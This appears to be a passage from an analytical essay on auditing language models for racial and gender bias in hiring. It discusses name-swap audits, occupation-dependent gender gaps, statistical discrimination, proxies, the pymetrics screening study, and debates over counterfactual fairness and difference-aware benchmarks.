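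GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The name changed its decision in 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favour of the white name and 443 times in favour of the Black one. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

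Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white names found in their training text, and that later post-training first reversed it and then moved the models towards neutrality. They didn't test this explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. The base models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's audit already leaned slightly towards Black candidates, so post-training had no preference for white candidates to reverse. (Those base models were newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, and their training text may have been different.)

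The "before" evidence also comes from only one model, GPT-3.5, and another audit of it found the opposite for gender. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had ten models score real, anonymised résumés and reported a "reverse gender hiring bias". *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises their results for healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of the ten models were biased against men in at least one of these industries, and GPT-3.5 was one of the two that showed significant bias in all three. The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but a model's age alone clearly doesn't tell us which group it will favour.

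### Opposite gaps that cancel out

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, examined the role of gender in both writing and scoring résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the résumés. The average gap between men and women across all the occupations was close to zero, but an average can hide large differences between jobs.

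Women's and men's scores differed within occupations. According to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of screening for the most male-dominated jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

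Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, said in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this helps to explain why earlier audits contradicted each other. If the gap is −2.7% in male-dominated jobs and +2.7% in female-dominated jobs, an audit with equal numbers of each averages zero. An audit with 70% male-dominated jobs averages −1.1%, and one with 70% female-dominated jobs averages +1.1%. Two auditors could therefore test the same model and report opposite biases because they chose different jobs.

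The scores followed women's share of each occupation. As with nurses, we can't tell from that share who would do the job well, even though the pattern may look like the use of a base rate.

Some of the difference arose when the models wrote the résumés, before any screening. Their résumés for women more often mentioned friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could tell whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81% of the time. The models also scored the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed. An auditor who changes the stated gender on a finished résumé measures this difference in scoring but misses the differences in how the résumés were written.

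The models also recommended salaries, which were 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Adding detail about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but didn't remove the bias in scoring. Carrasco Farré noted that telling the models to be gender-neutral changed very little, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

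Wang, Shen and Thaler didn't find the same split between occupations. Their estimates imply that post-trained models favoured women by about 11% even in the occupations with the smallest share of women, and that a larger share made no clear difference. The studies have only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, so neither result refutes the other. The tasks also differed, since one study had models score résumés and the other had them choose between two candidates.

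### Side-by-side comparison and separate rating

A very small preference may produce no gap when a model assesses candidates separately, but a complete one when it must choose between them. Suppose a model favours women very slightly, so that it would put a woman at 7.1 out of 10 and an otherwise identical man at 7.0. If it rates them separately in whole numbers, both get a 7. If it decides separately whether each deserves an interview, both probably get one. But if it must choose between them and always picks the higher score, it picks the woman every time.

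In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's résumé for jobs in 70 professions. Nearly all of the models preferred the women. Rozado reports that the results were closer to parity when models assessed résumés one at a time.

Comparison can also enlarge a preference that harms a disadvantaged group. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and paired each with a version in Standard American English that had the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models saw each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other.

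Even when they rated tweets separately, the models generally gave the standard versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, here the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. An average gap of 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives a d of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. For DeepSeek-V3, rating the tweets side by side increased d by an average of 52%. The gaps also grew for most traits in GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.1 model. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side condition widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

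The researchers then trained the Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but it worked less reliably when the model compared them. A developer who checked only separate ratings could therefore overestimate the improvement.

These ratings were of tweets, not job applicants, and an employer may never see an applicant's casual writing. But recruiters often need a shortlist, and having a model rank applicants against each other is closer to the side-by-side task. An audit of separate scores may therefore understate the preference applicants face.

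### Other reasons the audits disagree

An audit's results also depend on how it signals group membership. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more strongly than any other model did. Kondapally and colleagues tested a model of the same name and size, and it rated tweets in African-American Vernacular English as less intelligent and more incoherent. Post-training may have made models more careful about names and labels than about dialect, though neither study tested this.

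In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations between people and chatbots before a question about what starting salary to expect, without giving the models a name or identity label. They then compared the answers by the identity of the person who had written the conversation. Two open models recommended lower salaries to non-white applicants and higher salaries to women, whereas stating the applicant's gender in *Automating inequality?* lowered the recommendation for women. Comparing conversations is less tightly controlled than swapping names, because different people's conversations differ in more than the signs of their identity.

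Signalling gender by name can give different results from signalling it with a label. *Automating inequality?* found that when gender was signalled by name, five of the six models tested still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 recommended more.

Results for one attribute can also depend on another. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an audit of five models, using more than 360,000 résumés, that found lower scores for Black men and higher scores for Black women. Combining the results for men and women could make race seem unimportant. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for such interactions between attributes and found none that were statistically significant.

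The wording of a job advertisement can change how a model rates the same candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small open models rate how well jobs suited otherwise identical candidates. Advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores for women, and words like "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. In the main comparison the job title also changed, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the occupation may explain some of the effect. In the comparison for race, the researchers kept the titles constant, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" still lowered the scores of non-white candidates compared with advertisements that stressed equal opportunity.

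Some hiring software turns résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranks the résumés by how closely they match, without asking a chatbot for a decision. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports on three models used in this way. They favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, and men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. An employer can't assume that findings about one kind of system apply to the other.

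Whether a model shows bias can depend on the task. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit set in India, first had models invent people for various jobs. Women made up 98.6% of the gynaecologists and obstetricians invented by one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, but under 0.1% of its orthopaedic doctors. The models also seldom used surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have long faced discrimination. But when the models had a clear job description to match candidates against, they showed little or no bias on average.

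## What the counterfactual test can and cannot show

Most of the models in the hiring audits favoured one group when an auditor changed only a candidate's name or stated group. This didn't necessarily make their choices less accurate. An ideal Bayesian, who always gives the right probability for the evidence, would also change an answer whenever the group was informative.

In the hospital example, swapping the two people's genders would also swap which of them was more likely to be the doctor. The employer in Phelps's model would also change its answer if an applicant's group changed, because its formula uses the group mean. A predictor that always gives the correct probability will pass the counterfactual test only if, given the facts about each person, knowing their group adds no information about the outcome.

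If we already know that a person's group adds no information once we have the other facts, the test can prove an error. The charity chose its guests only by profession, so anyone who rated a female doctor less likely to be invited than a male doctor was wrong. Employers rarely know this much about job applicants.

### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

Employers who rely on group averages may have the averages wrong. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) argues that economists have mostly overlooked this possibility. It reviews research on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% of the papers distinguished dislike from statistical inference as a motive, but under 7% included inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

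The size of a gap in treatment doesn't reveal its cause. In simplified form,

gap in treatment = believed difference + preference for the group itself.

An employer who offers one group $8 more might believe its members are worth $8 more and have no preference between the groups. Or the employer might believe the difference is $3 and add $5 out of favouritism, or believe there is no difference and add all $8. Bohren and colleagues call the set of combinations of belief and preference that produce the same gap an isodiscrimination curve. A correspondence study can at best find the curve, but not which combination on it is the employer's.

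Measuring how the groups perform helps, but it doesn't establish the employer's motive. If the groups perform equally well, a researcher might conclude that the employer dislikes one of them, when the employer sincerely but wrongly believes that they perform differently.

Bohren and colleagues ran an online hiring experiment to separate the possibilities. People in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles and stated the most they would pay for each worker. Employers earned one cent for every question a hired worker answered correctly, so wages and performance were on the same scale. They also estimated each group's average score.

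| | Indian workers' advantage over Americans | Men's advantage over women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offers, in cents | 2.14 | 1.05 |
| Real scores | −0.65 | 3.32 |
| Employers' estimates of scores | 2.72 | 1.89 |

The third row suggests that employers wrongly expected Indian workers to do better than Americans and underestimated the gap in scores between men and women. Without it, the first two rows would suggest prejudice against Americans, who scored slightly higher but received lower offers, and against men, whose advantage in pay was smaller than their advantage in scores.

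The researchers then told employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers. The Indian workers' advantage fell by half, to 1.07 cents, while the men's advantage grew to 1.69 cents. (The change for men was statistically less certain, and practice with the task may have affected both changes.) Accurate information can therefore increase discrimination if people had been underestimating a real difference.

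### A model that favours one group by eight points

Suppose a model predicts applicants' job performance on a scale from 0 to 100. An audit finds that the model scores members of Group A 8 points higher than members of Group B with identical files. To find out whether this gap is accurate, the employer needs data on the actual job performance of people from both groups whose files are equally good.

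| Real difference between people with equal files | Model's error | Error if the model ignored the group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0 | 8 |
| 3 points | 5 | 3 |
| 0 points | 8 | 0 |

Consider a model whose preference assumes an 8-point difference between two groups. If the real difference is 8 points, the preference is accurate statistical discrimination, and removing it would make the predictions worse. If the real difference is 0, the preference has no factual basis. If it is 3, the model is right about which group does better, but it misjudges the gap by 5 points, while a model that ignored the group would misjudge it by only 3. The preference improves on ignoring the group only if the real difference is more than half as large as the model assumes. Showing that a stereotype contains some truth therefore doesn't establish that using it makes predictions more accurate.

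Measuring the difference requires data on many workers. If the performance of people with equal files has a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 50 workers from each group gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points. With 250 from each group, the margin is about 3.5 points, which is enough to tell a difference of 8 from one of 3.

Employers also see outcomes only for the people they hire. If they hire members of Group B only after an outstanding interview, those workers may do better than their files suggest, and the comparison will underestimate Group A's advantage. Hiring at random among applicants with equal files, or giving every applicant the same trial task, would avoid this problem.

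Discrimination can affect the measure of performance. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that baseball pitchers from minority groups expected unfair decisions from umpires and changed how they pitched, which made their recorded performance worse. An employer who used these records would find a real difference in the numbers, but would be wrong to treat it as a difference in ability.

### Why an unchanged choice doesn't rule out bias

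A model can pass the counterfactual test and still disadvantage a group through a proxy, a separate feature that carries information about the protected attribute.

Suppose a screening model never sees applicants' names or race. It accepts 60% of applicants from one postcode and 30% of those from elsewhere, although people from both places do the job equally well. If 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in the favoured postcode, the model will accept 54% of Group A and 36% of Group B. Changing an applicant's race can't change the decision, yet Group B's acceptance rate is only two-thirds of Group A's, a gap that job performance doesn't justify.

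Removing obvious proxies may not remove all information about a candidate's group. In the study of AI-written résumés, a program could usually identify the applicant's gender even without names and pronouns. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a method that resets sex, race and age to the values of the favoured groups and scores each person again. The test used census data, with high income as a stand-in for selection. Correcting the decisions that changed after the reset narrowed the gap between the groups' selection rates, but the remaining gap still failed the four-fifths guideline. One reason was that features the method treated as merit, such as education and weekly working hours, were also correlated with group membership.

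Education and working hours can be correlated with group membership and still be fair grounds for a decision. An auditor who resets every correlated feature will erase qualifications along with proxies for the group, but resetting too few will leave some proxies undetected. The auditor therefore needs a view about what the job requires to decide which features to reset.

Economists distinguish direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats otherwise identical applicants differently, from systemic discrimination, which can arise anywhere in the wider process. Onuchic describes an argument by Bohren, Hull and Imas that a hiring process can be discriminatory as a whole even if the hiring manager does not discriminate directly. For example, if an earlier employer refused to promote women, a manager who treats equal employment records equally will pass on the effect of that refusal.

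### Four million applications scored by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines a real hiring system that didn't use race as an input. The data cover 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened them all.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

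About 40% of applicants reported their race, but pymetrics' models scored applicants only on how they played the games. If an auditor had changed an applicant's recorded race, the score would have stayed the same. Information about race may still have influenced the models, because pymetrics tried to remove group disparities while developing them.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths guideline for disparate impact. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them had a statistically significant disparity against Black applicants with a ratio below the guideline, and 5.3% had one against Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. Combining the positions hid these disparities,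 much as averaging across occupations hid the gender gaps in résumé scores.

The study shows that large racial disparities can occur when race is not an input. US regulators can open an investigation on that basis. But it doesn't show that the disparities were unjustified or illegal, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance. They also couldn't determine whether the employers had a less discriminatory alternative. The disparities might reflect real differences in relevant traits if the scores predicted performance well, but otherwise the games rejected people for no good reason.

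The training method is one cause for doubt, because a model trained to recognise people who play like current employees doesn't necessarily recognise people who would do the job well. If an employer had mostly hired from one group, and the groups tended to play differently, the model could favour that group simply because its members resembled the existing staff. Employers could choose their best workers as examples, but even those workers had got through the old hiring process. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

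Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, states that the tools "increase racial bias". The evidence doesn't show an increase, because the researchers don't know whom the same employers would have selected without the tools.

Using one vendor for many jobs can also cause the same people to be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would leave only about 3% without one. The researchers also had 495 of the models score a sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job by the models' own standards. The repeated rejections concern individuals rather than racial groups, but they make Bolinger's worry about repeated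 errors more pressing.

### Letting other facts change with the group

The usual counterfactual test changes the group and keeps the rest of the file fixed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose also changing whatever depends on the group. On their definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

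P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. Here A is the person's group, X is the other information in the file, and Ŷ is the prediction. U stands for background factors that the group doesn't affect. The expression A←a′ means setting the group to a′ and recalculating everything that depends on it.

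Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to choose red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge this group, even if it ignores race.

Suppose a car's flashiness equals its driver's aggression score, plus 10 if the driver belongs to Group B. If a Group B driver's car has a flashiness of 60, the driver's aggression score is 50. One insurer uses flashiness as its estimate of aggression. Another subtracts 10 for Group B drivers. The table shows their estimates for this driver.

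| | Actual driver, in Group B | Group changed, car unchanged | Group and car both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer that ignores the group | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Insurer that adjusts for the group | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The insurer that ignores the group passes the usual test even though it overestimates the driver's aggression, and the one that adjusts for the group fails despite estimating it correctly. Kusner and colleagues' test gives the opposite result for both insurers, because the same driver in Group A would have chosen a car with a flashiness of 50.

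Their standard can also reject a perfectly accurate prediction. Suppose a bank could foresee exactly who would fail to repay a loan, and some people would fail only because prejudiced employers had refused to hire them. If those people had belonged to another group, they would have had jobs and repaid their loans. The bank's prediction therefore depends on their group, which makes it counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues recommend basing decisions on factors that group membership doesn't affect. This means giving up some accuracy to avoid passing on an earlier injustice, so someone who thinks a lender's job is to predict repayment will reject the standard.

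Researchers disagree about how much this standard differs from requiring equal outcomes. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If so, counterfactual fairness conflicts with Eva's base rate tracking whenever the groups' real rates differ. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two standards are equivalent.

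A rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. If it accepts the best half of one group and the worst half of another, both groups have the same acceptance rate, but many people would get a different decision if they changed groups. Rosenblatt replies that such a rule needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair.

### Can race or sex change on its own?

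In *Saturday Night Live*'s 1984 sketch "White Like Me", the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how people in New York treat him when they think he is white. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the usual way of testing for discrimination relies on the sketch's premise that a person's race can change while everything else about them stays the same.

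Kohler-Hausmann objects that the test reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. Most scholars regard race as a social category that institutions such as slavery, immigration law and segregated housing created and still sustain. Its signs affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two files that differ only in the name may not be equivalent. For example, a recruiter may see a place at an expensive school as a sign of privilege under one name and of exceptional talent under another. The models that gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills may have learned something similar.

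Kohler-Hausmann concludes that we can't detect discrimination just by measuring the effect of race. When we call an act discriminatory, we criticise it as well as describe it, so we also need an account of what race is and what fair treatment requires.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the objection to sex, using a case from the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s, its graduate schools admitted 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants. Women did about as well as men within departments, and the overall gap arose because more women had applied to departments that were harder to get into.

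Overall admission rates of 44% for men and 35% for women can arise even when changing the sex on an application would never change a decision. For example, one department might admit 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex. These overall rates would result if 60% of men but only 37.5% of women applied to the first department and the rest applied to the second.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats discrimination in this case as the direct effect of sex on admission, leaving out the effect through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this assumes sex is a physical trait that exists first and then causes social differences. They think many of those differences are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society. If being steered towards certain subjects is one of them, we can't change an applicant's sex and hold the subject fixed without changing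 what the category means. On this view, the university could treat every application equally and still be asked why it offered so few places in the subjects women chose.

### Changing the signal instead

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) defends the standard experiments on the grounds that they change a signal of race rather than anyone's race. When researchers put a distinctively Black name on a résumé, they need to show only that employers take the name as a sign of race and respond to it. They don't need to imagine how the applicant's childhood would have differed had the applicant been of another race.

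This is a good defence of name swaps as a test of direct discrimination. The test suits language models particularly well, because auditors know exactly what text a model received and can change one word. Weinberger also accepts that race may be socially constructed, since a constructed category can still have recognisable signals.

But the auditor must choose a signal that conveys race and little else. If a name also suggests wealth or poverty, a change in the model's choice might reflect class. Weinberger adds that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on social facts and moral judgements. The defence also doesn't extend easily to indirect proxies, as in redlining, where lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods.

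The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) object that researchers present tests of discrimination as value-free when the tests depend on a theory of race and a theory of fair treatment. They state that they don't consider such tests impossible or misguided. Weinberger could accept much of this objection and still use the name swap.

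### Clara, Mike and Vincent

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) responds to Kohler-Hausmann by changing whom a person is compared with. In its imagined example, a university grants tenure, a permanent academic job, based only on the number of papers published. It rejects Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12, but gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18.

Clara has no case when compared with Mike, because the university treated their equal records equally. This is a *ceteris paribus* comparison, with everything else the same. But research shows that parenthood tends to reduce mothers' academic output more than fathers'. If Clara would have published 18 papers without this extra burden, then Vincent is the right comparison, and she has a case. Álvarez and Ruggieri call this second comparison *mutatis mutandis*, meaning with the necessary changes made. They don't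 claim it is always better.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) applies the idea to bank loans. In one example, a bank rejects a woman with an annual salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The paper's causal model estimates that if she were a man, her salary would be 50,796 and her balance 13,852. The paper then compares the bank's decisions about women like her with its decisions about men like her male counterpart. Across the paper's tests, this method found more potential cases of discrimination than comparing men and women with the same finances.

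The extra cases depend on the causal model. If motherhood had reduced Clara's output by three papers instead of six, her comparator would have 15 papers, and we don't know whether the university would give him tenure. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that such a model can't be checked against a known truth, and they treat it as an agreed view of the problem.

Even a perfect causal model would not settle who should correct an injustice. The bank could point out that the woman must repay the loan from her actual salary of 35,000, not the 50,796 she might have earned. The adjusted comparison may reveal an injustice in the labour market, but we would need a further argument to hold the bank responsible for correcting it. The case against the university is stronger if, for example, its own lack of parental leave caused Clara to publish less.

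### When the answer should change

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups alike. In response, they wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each.

One question concerns a clothing shop that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. The model must choose whether the shop may forbid a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. A model that treated the cap and the hijab alike would get the law wrong.

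Wang and colleagues separate three types of benchmark. Descriptive benchmarks test factual knowledge, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative benchmarks test value judgements, such as which of two assumptions about people would do more harm. Correlation benchmarks measure associations, for instance by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without specifying whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it should be. They wrote four descriptive and four normative benchmarks, but left out correlation benchmarks because these don't determine when a difference between groups is correct.

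Half of the questions in each benchmark call for distinguishing between groups, and half call for treating them alike. The researchers use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made when groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model makes the correct distinction in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for one, but also distinguishes between groups in 200 of the 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 75%. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would score about 33% on both.

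In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, all of which are now old. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on established fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

The researchers tested three of the larger models with four prompts meant to reduce bias, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but also led models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. Google's Gemini image tool had a similar problem.

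The descriptive results are the most convincing, because a false answer about an occupation is a mistake whatever one thinks about fairness. The normative questions depend on contested values. One is whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and a model would lose points if its answers opposed affirmative action, because the researchers hold a different view. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose benchmarks whose values fit their purpose.

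### Four possible results

To interpret a counterfactual test, we need to know whether the real rates differ between groups. In the table below, "real rates" means the rates among people with the same facts in their files, in the population that matters for the decision.

| | Real rates differ | Real rates are the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice changes** | The preference may be accurate if its direction and size match the real difference. Whether it is permissible is a separate question. Example: charging women more for pensions because they live longer on average. | The preference has no basis in a real difference. It may come from a false belief or favouritism. Example: preferring one fictional village in the hiring game. |
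| **Choice doesn't change** | Ignoring the group makes predictions less accurate, but fairness or the law may require it. Examples: equal pension contributions, or the insurer that ignores the driver's group and overcharges Group B. | The model is right not to respond to the group directly, but a proxy may still put one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Example: preferring applicants from a postcode that has nothing to do with performance. |
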